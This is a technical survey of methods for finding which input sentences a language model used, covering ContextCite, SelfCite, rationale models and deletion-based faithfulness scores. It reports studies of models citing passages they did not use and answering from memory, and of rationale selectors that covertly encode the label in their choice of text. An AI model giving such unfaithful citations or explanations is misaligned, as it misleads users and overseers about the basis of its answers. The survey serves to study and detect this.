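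ContextCite may find no source for a statement that follows from an earlier part of the response, even though the information ultimately came from the document. For example, if a response says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the model can compute the age from the birth year it has already written. Deleting the document sentence that gives the birth year therefore hardly affects the probability of the age.

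### When either of two sentences is enough

Two sentences in the Crawford biography each show that she had four marriages. Suppose the model answers "four" with probability 1 if its input includes either sentence and with probability 0 if it includes neither. Leave-one-out then gives both sentences a score of zero, because deleting one leaves the other, so it identifies no source for the answer.

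Random deletion avoids this, because a quarter of the masks remove both sentences. For simplicity, we fit the surrogate directly to the probabilities, with no LASSO penalty. The weight of the first sentence is the average probability of "four" when the mask keeps that sentence, minus the average when the mask drops it. That is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the second sentence gets the same weight. The constant b is 0.25.

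| Sentences kept | Actual probability of "four" | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| First only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

ContextCite fits log-odds. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0, each sentence would get a weight of about 4.6.

The surrogate identifies both sentences but gets their combined effect wrong. It predicts that deleting one from the full document would lower the probability by half, but the probability would not change. The held-out check would give little sign of this error, because the rank correlation over these four masks is 0.82.

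Now suppose the answer requires both sentences, as when one names Emily Beecham's series and the other dates its second season. The probability is 1 with both sentences and 0 otherwise. Each sentence again gets a weight of 0.5, so the weights don't show whether both sentences are needed or either one is enough. Leave-one-out does show this, because removing either sentence here lowers the probability from 1 to 0. Running the model on each sentence alone would also show it, with two more calls.

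Repetition weakens the scores further. If any one of k sentences is enough on its own, each matters only when the mask drops all the others, so its weight is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, or about 0.06 when k = 5. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that repeated information is a likely cause of failure.

### Searching for a mask or a set of sentences

Scores rank the sentences but don't determine how many to return. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose the rationale's length separately for each input. They try rationales of increasing length, delete each from the text, and keep the one whose deletion changes the classifier's output most. They choose among scoring methods in the same way, because no single method works best on every input. On MultiRC, the average rationale shrank from 20% of the words to 15%. Because this procedure optimizes the same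 output change that deletion tests later measure, good results on those tests are partly due to the selection itself.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, search for the mask directly. Each word gets a value between 0 and 1 that blends its vector with that of an empty padding token. Gradient descent adjusts these values while the classifier stays fixed, so as to minimize

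−log p(c | kept text) + log p(c | remaining text) + size penalty + smoothness penalty

where c is the label to explain. The first term favors text that is enough for the label. The second favors leaving nothing useful behind, as the complement predictor does when a selector is in training. The smoothness penalty encourages neighboring words to have similar values.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested this on film reviews with a BERT classifier trained only on labels. The masks agreed with human annotators better than those of any other method they tried, with a token F1 of 0.473 against 0.436 for LIME. Without the second term, the score fell to 0.396. On comprehensiveness, the masks scored 0.518, slightly above LIME's 0.496 but well below the 0.728 of Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and records how the output changes. The method requires gradients, and so access to the weights.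 One explanation takes hundreds of passes, or two to three minutes for BERT, and a large language model would take much longer. Giving all the words in a sentence one shared value would adapt the method to sentences, but they tested only words.

Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Evidence*, search over whole pieces of evidence instead. Their main task is to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. The evidence consists of hourly summaries of vital signs and laboratory values, along with short chunks of radiology reports, typically three sentences long. The search starts from an empty set and adds one piece at a time. It scores each candidate set by

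confidence in the original prediction + (1 − change in predicted probability) − 0.05 × number of pieces

After each step it keeps the eight best sets, a procedure called beam search. It stops when a set reproduces the original prediction closely enough, or after ten steps.

With five pieces of evidence, the model's AUROC was 0.800, compared with 0.806 when it used everything. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. Across six tasks, five pieces preserved at least 98% of the full score. The predicted probability differed from the original by 0.040 on average, about half the error from taking the five top-scoring pieces. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did just as well with five pieces, at 0.039. The search did better with a single piece, with an error of 0.096 compared with SHAP's 0.123.

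These results provide little evidence about finding sentences, because most of the information was in the measurements. With report chunks alone, the AUROC was only 0.559. The search also explains a model that Nnamdi and colleagues built for the purpose, which adds the outputs of separate networks for measurements and text. Trying a new set of pieces takes little computation in this model, and the whole search adds about 13 milliseconds per patient. With 44 candidate pieces, ten steps can involve more than 2,800 evaluations, and each would require a full call to an ordinary language model.

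One patient's case shows why the evidence for a prediction has to come from the model that made it. Nnamdi and colleagues' model wrongly predicted that the patient would survive. The search showed that it had relied on stable oxygen levels and ignored the patient's consciousness scores. A language model assessing the same patient correctly predicted death and cited persistently low consciousness scores. That evidence was medically sounder, but it would be a false explanation of why the first model predicted survival.

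### Models that cite their own evidence

The simplest approach is to number the sentences and ask the language model to cite them as it answers. This needs only the model's text output, so it works with any commercial system. A citation points to specific sentences in the document, unlike a chain of reasoning, which the model generates freely. But the model also generates the citation as text, usually after the statement it is meant to support.

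Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training can write "Berlin" and then cite a document that agrees. This post-rationalization, as they call it, produces the same output as a model that used the document.

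One experiment tested for unfaithful citations in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters trained to answer with citations. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a document that did not support the statement, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Because the documents were altered to induce false citations, these rates don't measure how often the model's citations are unfaithful in normal use. The results show that the model often places citations by matching words, but not that its answers came from memory.

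van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and observed whether the model became more likely to begin a citation. For the question about Uganda's capital, much depended on whether the name "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the components involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes, at least in this model and on questions about single facts. The analysis requires the model's weights.

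Models are no more reliable when asked which parts of the input mattered. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three language models decide whether two database records describe the same thing. They asked the models to name the fields or words behind each decision, and to give changes that would reverse it. Across ten datasets, the explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and the two kinds agreed poorly. Post hoc methods were much more trustworthy but too expensive to run routinely on language models. A hybrid called Ellmer, which starts a post hoc search from the model's own explanation, came close to the quality of the post hoc methods at as little as a tenth of the cost. The study covers fields and words in short records, so it supports the same approach for sentences only by analogy.

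### Rewarding citations that matter

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, apply a similar idea to sentences. The model proposes citations, and deletion tests decide between them. For a statement r, a document C and a set of cited sentences E, the reward is

log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The reward is high if the cited sentences alone make the statement probable and the rest of the document does not, so it favors citing all the evidence over citing just enough. In the Crawford example, if the statement has probability 0.99 with at least one marriage sentence and 0.01 with neither, citing one gives a reward of zero, because the other supports the statement equally well. Citing both gives log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6.

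The model samples ten citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. Removing duplicates leaves fewer than five on average, so this takes about ten extra calls per statement. To avoid these calls, Chuang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to prefer the winning citations over its original ones. They corrected for length so that the model wouldn't simply learn to cite more. Without the correction, citations averaged 153 tokens across all the test datasets instead of 106, and precision on HotpotQA was 62.9 instead of 82.3.

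The figures below are citation F1 scores averaged over five datasets with long documents.

| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 calls | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 calls | 68.9 |
| Model trained on example citations | 73.8 |
| Same model, best of ten by reward | 77.5 |
| Same model, fine-tuned with the reward | 77.9 |
| Same model, fine-tuned, then best of ten | 79.1 |

The starting model had learned to cite from examples that other language models produced. Chuang and colleagues also trained a version without those examples, starting with ContextCite's selections instead. That version reached 71.5, but its answers were less correct, scoring 64.7 compared with 71.7 for the original model.

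These scores measure whether GPT-4o judged that the cited sentences support the statement. Wallat and colleagues call this correctness, whereas the reward is meant to promote faithfulness. ContextCite's lower scores are not evidence that it is worse at finding the sentences the model used. If a model based its statement on a sentence it had misread, ContextCite should return that sentence, but GPT-4o would count the citation as an error.

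### What each method requires

Leave-one-out, ContextCite and SelfCite's reward all need the probability that the model assigns to an answer the user supplies. Anyone can compute this for a model with public weights, but Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models do not expose these probabilities. With a closed model, a user can still delete sentences, ask again and see whether the answer changes, though this misses any effect too small to change the answer.

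| Method | Access needed | Extra work for one answer | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Answer probabilities | One call per sentence | Whether a low-scoring sentence has a substitute |
| ContextCite | Answer probabilities | 32 to 256 calls | Whether high-scoring sentences are alternatives or work together |
| Optimized mask | Weights | Hundreds of passes with gradients | Whether the model treats partly faded words like real text |
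| Tree-of-Evidence | A model built to score separate pieces of evidence | Up to thousands of cheap evaluations | Whether the model used this set or another that gives the same output |
| The model's own citations | Text output | None | Whether the cited sentence affected the answer |
| SelfCite | Answer probabilities, and weights for fine-tuning | About ten calls per statement, or none after fine-tuning | Whether a particular citation affected the answer, unless someone computes its reward |

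### When the answer came from memory

A language model may remember from its training data that Crawford married four times. It can answer "four" without using the biography, then find and cite a sentence that supports the answer. A reader can't detect this by checking the citation, because the cited sentence does support the answer.

An answer in the model's memory has the same effect on deletion-based methods as another sufficient sentence, except that it can't be deleted. The probability of "four" stays high whichever sentences are deleted, so leave-one-out and ContextCite give every sentence a score near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this the right result because the answer does not depend on the document. But the scores would be the same if the model had read the answer in the document and would have used its memory only if the answer had been missing. A score near zero therefore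 shows that the model could have answered without the sentence, but leaves open whether it used the sentence.

SelfCite's reward doesn't prevent such citations either. Suppose the model gives "four" a probability of 0.95 without the relevant sentence and 0.99 with it. The reward is log(0.99/0.95), or 0.04, for citing the sentence and −0.04 for citing nothing, so it slightly favors the citation.

To measure how often this happens, Abbas and colleagues took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the retrieved passages and the model's answer, replaced it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the new answer contains the new number, the model must have used the passages; if it repeats the old one, the model used its memory. When the altered passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, one model still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

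In six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear outcome came from memory. Within one family, the rate rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. Abbas and colleagues did not test whether it keeps rising in larger models. In the four models that cited consistently, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for other claims.

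The rates depend on how much the year was changed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the rate was 4.6% when the year moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. A model should ignore an absurd date, so the higher rate partly reflects how well the model spots errors. An early version of the test roughly doubled the measured rates because it left the passages' titles unedited, and models could read the original year there.

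Abbas and colleagues then checked whether existing methods could pick out the claims from memory. They again used AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Checking whether a passage supports the claim | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| ContextCite, tested on one model | 0.51 |
| Leave-one-out, over passages | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Comparing predictions of the number with and without the passages | 0.70 to 0.88 |

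Checking whether the passages support a claim fails to identify claims from memory, even though the passages were edited to contradict them. Deletion does little better. The most successful method compares how certain the model is about the disputed number with and without the passages. If the model is already certain without them, the claim is more likely to come from memory. But no more than 45% of the claims this method flagged came from memory.

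This method doesn't show whether the model used the passages, because it only tests whether the model can answer without them. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but when given passages with the number altered, it gave the altered number for 191 of those 220.

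## When the selection itself carries the answer

Explaining a model after training means estimating which sentences it used. A select-then-predict model seems to need no estimate, because its developer knows which sentences the predictor received. For this reason, Jain and colleagues call FRESH faithful by construction. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* calls the property "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected text contributed nothing to the prediction. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* makes the stronger claim that restricting the predictor to the selected words ensures that those words were responsible for the label.

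That last step doesn't follow, because the selector still reads the whole document. Jacovi and Goldberg, and Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, raise the problem of label encoding, in which the selector's choice of sentences reveals the answer.

### A selector that has already computed the label

Suppose that every film review in a dataset opens with a neutral remark such as "I saw this on a Tuesday" and closes with another, such as "The film runs for two hours." The selector reads the whole review and classifies it as positive or negative. It keeps the opening sentence if the review is positive and the closing sentence if it is negative. The predictor then only has to learn to output "positive" for an opening sentence and "negative" for a closing one.

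This system can be as accurate as a classifier that reads full reviews, even when the sentence it selects, such as "I saw this on a Tuesday", gives no reason to call the review positive.

Zheng and colleagues show that a selector can pass the answer to the predictor through rationales that look sensible. In one example, a classifier labels the full text, and the selector then keeps the three most positive words after a positive label or the three most negative after a negative one. The hidden classifier determines the answer, and the selected words may not reflect its reasons. A developer could train one network to imitate both the classifier and the selection rule. The resulting model would have the ordinary selector-and-predictor architecture, with no visible sign of the hidden step. A complement predictor would not catch the problem either, because the selector can keep all the relevant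 text and add the signal to it.

Jacovi and Goldberg call a selector that steers the predictor in this way a dominant selector. In their example of the review of a film about Iran, the selector might choose "negative" because of the word "Iran" and then keep only "disappointed". The predictor then outputs "negative", the label that "disappointed" suggests. If the selector keeps "disappointed" only after choosing "negative" because of "Iran", the two words predict the label equally well in the training data.

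### How much a choice of sentences can carry

Even under a strict length limit, the choice of sentences can encode a two-way label. The label needs only 1 bit, which is the information in one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer. A choice among n equally likely options can carry log₂ n bits, so choosing one sentence out of ten can carry about 3.3 bits, and choosing two out of ten, which can be done in 45 ways, can carry about 5.5 bits.

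Length penalties can encourage encoding. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) study joint training with a penalty that grows with the number of selected units. They prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many units as labels, the best solution selects at most one unit. A different unit can stand for each label, even when a genuine rationale would need several. When the label is uncertain, the selection can encode a probability instead. For example, the 45 pairs of sentences could stand for 45 levels of confidence.

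A selector can also leave out the information that determined which evidence mattered. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. An abnormal result for troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan the relevant evidence. If the result is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can show only the relevant image, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives. The explanation then omits a test that influenced every prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove that a length penalty favors this omission too. *Hide&Seek* (2026) finds that two joint-training methods, L2X and INVASE, can still leak information when the label depends only on which range a feature falls in, such as whether it is negative.

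These proofs describe the best solutions to the training objective, which actual training may not reach. They show that encoding is possible and sometimes favored, but not that a particular model does it.

### Leaks through sentence vectors and positions

Information can also leak without any code, as in the single-network design of Jiang and colleagues. If a network computes a sentence's vector from the whole document, the vector for "I saw this on a Tuesday" may contain information about the complaints that follow.

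The information-bottleneck model is harder to classify. Paranjape and colleagues define the predictor's input as the mask multiplied by the sentence vectors, which the selector computes from the full input. Taken literally, this would leak information from the dropped sentences to the predictor. But they also describe the predictor as a second BERT, with the mask applied in every layer and at every attention head, and in their appendix, they give its input as the query followed by the masked text. On this reading, which fits the two-network design better, the predictor encodes the kept sentences itself, without the dropped ones. Anyone reusing the model should check that the predictor starts from the words and not from the selector's output.

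Even then, the input may still reveal where the selected sentences were. BERT adds a position signal to every token, so if dropped sentences leave blanks, the predictor can distinguish sentence 1 from sentence 10 without using the words in either. *Towards Faithful Explanations* has its predictor encode the selected words afresh, which prevents leaks through vectors, but its formula zeroes out dropped words in place. Closing the gaps and renumbering the tokens removes the signal of their original positions, though the wording can still give the position away, since "I saw this on a Tuesday" sounds like an opening.

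| What the predictor reads | What can still leak |
|---|---|
| Vectors computed from the whole document | Content of dropped sentences, positions, and the selector's choice |
| Original text with blanks for dropped sentences | Positions and the selector's choice |
| Kept sentences, joined and renumbered | The selector's choice, through the wording and number of sentences |
| Each sentence separately, before any selection | The fact that no other sentence scored higher |

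The last row is the method of Glockner and colleagues. In their model, "I saw this on a Tuesday" cannot lead to a prediction of "positive" in one review and "negative" in another, and no network reads the other sentences before choosing it. The comparison between sentences still carries some information. For example, an irrelevant sentence may be selected with the prediction "false" only because no sentence supports the candidate answer. Jacovi and Goldberg count such default answers among what they call Trojan explanations, which carry information in ways a user would not expect.

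### Scoring rationales with a predictor trained on random subsets

Training a new predictor on a system's rationales won't expose a code, because the new predictor can learn the code too. EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains it on random selections instead:

1. For each training example, keep each unit with probability one half, regardless of its content.
2. Train an evaluator to predict the label from the kept units.
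3. Give the trained evaluator the system's rationales and measure its accuracy.

A random choice carries no information about the label, so the evaluator can learn only from the content. In the example with neutral sentences, openings would be equally common in positive and negative reviews, so the evaluator's accuracy on the rationales would be about 50%.

Jethani and colleagues applied the test to methods that select pixels from images of handwritten digits. They built BASE-X, a jointly trained method, for comparison. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections so that it can't adapt to a selector that encodes the answer in its choices.

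| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy of the EVAL-X evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected a single pixel, and its predictor recognized the digit from that pixel 96% of the time. The evaluator did little better than guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognize an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections for 50 of the X-rays. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29.

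EVAL-X needs one adjustment for sentences. If a document has 15 sentences and each has an even chance of being kept, only about one random subset in 2,200 contains exactly one sentence. The evaluator would be trained on very few one-sentence inputs, and a low score on a one-sentence rationale might reflect the lack of training instead of encoding. Training on random subsets of the same size as the rationales solves the problem without revealing the label.

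A high score is harder to interpret. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, report that simple schemes for encoding the label can achieve optimal EVAL-X scores. EVAL-X tests whether the selected text predicts the label, so a selector that computes the label first and then picks a sentence that agrees with it will pass. Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector probably would too.

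### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make the idea precise. Let v be a set of sentences, a their content, and E a variable that equals 1 if the selector picks exactly that set. The selection encodes the label y if, for some selections that occur with nonzero probability,

q(y | content of v is a, E = 1) ≠ q(y | content of v is a)

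Learning that the selector picked these sentences changes the probability of the label, even for someone who has already read them. The selector in the earlier example picks "I saw this on a Tuesday" only in positive reviews. If half of all reviews that open with that sentence are positive, learning that it was picked raises the probability of a positive label from 0.5 to 1.

Encoding can also occur when the selected text is relevant. Puli and colleagues analyze a case with three random binary inputs: two clues and a switch. The switch determines which clue applies, and the label matches that clue 90% of the time. Suppose the selector shows only the clue that applies. If the first clue reads "positive" and we don't know which clue applies, the probability of a positive label is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Once we know that the selector picked the first clue, the probability is 0.9, because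 the selection reveals the value of the hidden switch.

Their detection score, STRIPE-X, is the average log probability that an EVAL-X evaluator gives to the label, minus a multiple of ENCODE-METER. ENCODE-METER is the average mutual information between E and the label once the content is known. Puli and colleagues use a multiplier of 20. The scores for the clues and the switch are as follows.

| Selection | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
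|---|---|---|---|
| The clue that applies | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always the first clue | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| The clue that applies, plus the switch | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

If the selector may show only one input, EVAL-X alone scores the encoding selection higher than a less useful, non-encoding one. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot be encoding, but a short rationale often can't reach that score. Their proof also concerns log probabilities, whereas accuracy is less demanding because it requires only that the right label rank first. For a balanced two-way label, guessing scores a log probability of −0.69, and a STRIPE-X score below that suggests encoding.

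They tested this on images made of four patches, in which a color determined whether the upper or the lower animal picture set the label. STRIPE-X scores were lower for the three encoding selections (−0.87 to −5.95) than for the two non-encoding ones (−0.38 and −0.61). REAL-X, limited to one patch, also produced an encoding selection, showing the relevant animal on every image and leaving out the color. In the simulations of Jethani and colleagues, which had no such limit, REAL-X always kept the deciding feature. Training on random subsets therefore guards against arbitrary codes, but a tight length limit can still exclude the information that made the evidence relevant.

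Language models can leave out such information too. Puli and colleagues wrote reviews that used one adjective after "my day was" and another after "the movie was", then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 to label each review and select all the words it had used. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the movie but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

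Estimating the score for ordinary documents would be hard. It requires a model of how likely the selector is to pick a given sentence when the rest of the document is unknown, and most sentences appear only once in a dataset. The multiplier of 20 also magnifies any error in that estimate.

### Encoding the selected text again

A simpler test is to copy the selected sentences into a new input, with no blanks or stored vectors, and run the predictor again. If the answer changes, something other than the text probably contributed to it. The developer can then restore the blanks and original positions but recompute the vectors. If the original answer returns, the predictor was probably using the positions.

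The answer can also change because the predictor handles excerpts badly. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) describe a dilemma in measuring how much information a rationale contains. A model trained only on full texts may underestimate this amount because its training included no excerpts, while a model trained on rationales may overestimate it by learning a code in which the selection itself signals the answer. The paper suggests that the true amount lies between the two results.

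Carton and colleagues used gold rationales in their experiments, and even these seemed to leak labels. In e-SNLI, a dataset of short text pairs with highlighted words, annotators had different highlighting instructions for each label. A BERT model trained on both the full text and the highlighted words alone reached nearly 100% accuracy when given only the highlighted words, which Carton and colleagues attribute to leakage. On MultiRC, a model trained only on full documents had 68% accuracy with the full document and 74% with the gold rationale. For models trained only on full documents, deleting the other words worked better than replacing them with BERT's mask token, so the fresh input should contain only the selected text.

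Running the same predictor again on a fresh copy of the selection cannot reveal a code in the wording. If the predictor has learned to treat sentences like "I saw this on a Tuesday" as signs of a positive label, it will give the same answer again. An evaluator trained on random subsets has had no chance to learn that code, so the two tests complement each other.

### False links in clean data

Training can create a code even when the dataset contains no misleading pattern. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. If an untrained selector happens to keep them more often in positive reviews, the predictor can learn to treat a full stop as a positive sign. The selector then does better by keeping full stops in positive reviews, which strengthens the link. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* attributes the problem to the fact that a pattern can be independent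 of the label in the data but correlated with it in the sample the selector draws.

To show how easily a predictor learns such links, Liu and colleagues had a selector keep a random 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had mostly memorized noise. The experiment shows how a false link can start, but it doesn't show that the link will survive joint training.

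Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by training a third network, the attacker, to select text from each review that makes the predictor give the wrong label. In the example with neutral sentences, the attacker would select the opening of a negative review, and the predictor would label the review positive. Such attacks often succeeded against the standard design.

The remedy, A2I, trains the predictor to give each label equal probability when it reads the attacker's selection. The predictor then stops treating an opening sentence as a sign of a positive review, so choosing one no longer helps the selector. With this training, the attack success rate fell to around 50%, about what random answers would give. The predictor should still be able to use genuine evidence, even though the attacker can select a sentence of praise from a negative review. Praise is at least as common in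 positive reviews, and Liu and colleagues calculate that the predictor would still give the positive label a probability of at least 0.75 when it reads praise.

A2I also brought the rationales closer to human annotations. With about 10% of words selected, rationale F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for the appearance of beers and from 33.5 to 47.1 for hotel service. Accuracy on hotel service was 97.5% before and 97.0% after, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Each of these text results comes from a single random seed.

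### How often encoding happens

To test whether masks reveal a model's answers in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict each model's decision from its mask alone, without the text. The figures are percentages.

| | SST | AG News | IMDB | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.1 | 33.5 |
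| Bastings and colleagues | 62.8 | 42.4 | – | – |
| FRESH | 52.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 | 38.9 |

The masks usually contained some information about the answer, but far too little to determine it. FRESH's masks contained less such information than the jointly trained models' masks on three of the four datasets. FRESH trains its scoring model separately from the final predictor, so the two cannot learn to encode the answer in the mask.

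Punctuation and capital letters in the selected text also made some answers predictable. On IMDB, a classifier given only counts of these and the text's length predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model 57.8% of the time. With the same counts from the full reviews, accuracy was 51.2%.

As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, none of this proves that the predictors used these signals. A mask can also correlate with the label when the selector is only picking relevant evidence. If critics tend to put complaints at the end of a review, such a selector will pick later sentences in negative reviews. All these models selected words, so the rates may differ for sentences.

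### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg's own proposal is to stop pretending that selection comes first. Their predict-select-verify procedure has three steps:

1. The predictor labels the full text.
2. The selector chooses part of the text to support that label.
3. The predictor reads the chosen part alone, and the system accepts it only if the label is the same.

The selector can't influence the answer, because the predictor has already given it. The predictor is also as accurate as a full-text model, whereas restricting it to the selected text usually lowers accuracy. In the results that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, the design of Lei and colleagues made 22% more errors on IMDB than a full-text model, and FRESH made 15% more. However, the predictor must be able to handle partial texts, so Jacovi and Goldberg include randomly masked examples in its training.

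Zheng and colleagues prefer rationales that come before the prediction, and they object that step 3 runs the model on unfamiliar, partly masked input. They think the selector itself has to be understandable. To test current selectors, they replaced single words in SST sentences with near-synonyms. When the predicted label stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. Graduate students with machine-learning experience then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would give about 40. The selectors were evidently hard to predict, but that doesn't show that they encoded labels.

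Predict-select-verify supports a weaker claim than select-then-predict models seem to. It shows that the predictor gives the same label from the displayed text alone, but other text may have produced the original answer. In the review of the film about Iran, "disappointed" would pass the check if the predictor labeled that word alone negative, even if "Iran" had determined the label for the full review. Passing also means little when the predictor can produce the answer from the query alone.

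## Testing by deleting sentences

Predict-select-verify compares only labels, so it doesn't measure how confident the predictor is. It also doesn't test the model on the input with the rationale removed. For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues defined scores for both the rationale alone and the input without it.

### The two scores

Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label j after reading the full document x. The model then reads the rationale r alone, and separately the document without the rationale, x∖r. The scores are

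sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

A good rationale has sufficiency near zero, because the model gives almost the same probability from the rationale alone as from the full text. It also has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the model's confidence.

Suppose a model reads the whole Joan Crawford biography, predicts that the text supports the claim that she married four times, and gives "Crawford married four times" as its rationale. The probabilities in this example are invented.

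| What the model reads along with the claim | Probability of "supported" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The full biography | 0.90 | – |
| The rationale alone | 0.85 | Sufficiency 0.05 |
| Everything except the rationale | 0.80 | Comprehensiveness 0.10 |
| Everything except both marriage sentences | 0.50 | Comprehensiveness of the pair 0.40 |

Either score can be negative, meaning the model became more confident after the deletion. Sign conventions vary between papers, so published numbers can't be compared without checking the formulas. Hsia and colleagues reverse sufficiency so that higher is better. For sufficiency in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) count negative differences as zero and subtract the result from 1, so their version can't show that a rationale worked better than the full text.

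Some methods rank every word instead of choosing a fixed rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results. They also score a random ranking, because without it a low score could be mistaken for a small but real effect. On FEVER, ranking words by attention weight gave a comprehensiveness of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for the random ranking. Sufficiency was 0.122 for both. LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency of 0.014.

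### When another sentence says the same thing

The sentence that almost repeats the claim has a comprehensiveness of only 0.10 because the model can still use the other marriage sentence. Deleting both sentences lowers the probability by 0.40.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model to show that redundancy limits the score of even a perfect explanation. In a version for sentences, the model's output is 0.7 if the document contains sentence A or B, plus 0.3 if it contains C or D. With all four present, the output is 1. The score is the average drop from 1 as the sentences are deleted one by one. The best order is A, B, C, D, which gives drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, an average of 0.6. If the model instead needs both A and B for the 0.7, and both C and D for the 0.3, the best order gives drops of 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.925.

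Comprehensiveness is also low when the model can answer without the document. Running the model once on the query alone distinguishes the two cases. In the example, deleting the two marriage sentences lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50, so the model can't have reached 0.80 from the claim alone.

There are several ways to find the duplicates:

- Delete the rationale, have the explanation method rank the remaining sentences again, delete the new top sentence, and continue until the probability is close to its value for the query alone.
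- Run the model on each sentence alone and group the sentences that give the same answer with high confidence. For an average FEVER document, this takes about 12 calls.
- Where annotators marked several gold rationales, delete all of them together.

The results for the single sentence and for the group should appear side by side. The 0.40 is the result for the pair, so printing it under a display that shows only "Crawford married four times" would be misleading. A group's result should also be compared with the result for a random group of the same size, because deleting more text usually changes the output more.

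### Models that select before they predict

DeYoung and colleagues computed neither score for select-then-predict models, which they regard as faithful by design. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) point out in *UNIREX* that such a design guarantees only sufficiency.

Sufficiency is guaranteed to be zero because the system's output on the full document, m(x), is already the predictor's output on the selected sentences, m(r). It is zero even if the selector picks "I saw this on a Tuesday" to signal a positive review, or if the predictor ignores the selected sentence and answers from the claim. A nonzero value is more informative because it points to information leaking from something besides the selected text.

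This holds only if the tester gives the rationale directly to the predictor. If the rationale goes through the whole system, the selector runs again, and a selector that keeps 20% of its input will discard most of the rationale.

To measure comprehensiveness, the tester must decide what to do with the leftover sentences. Giving them directly to the fixed predictor tests whether the selector left usable evidence behind. In the Crawford example the selector did, because the other sentence about the marriage is among them. But the predictor learned from short selections, so its answer may be erratic when it reads 11 sentences at once.

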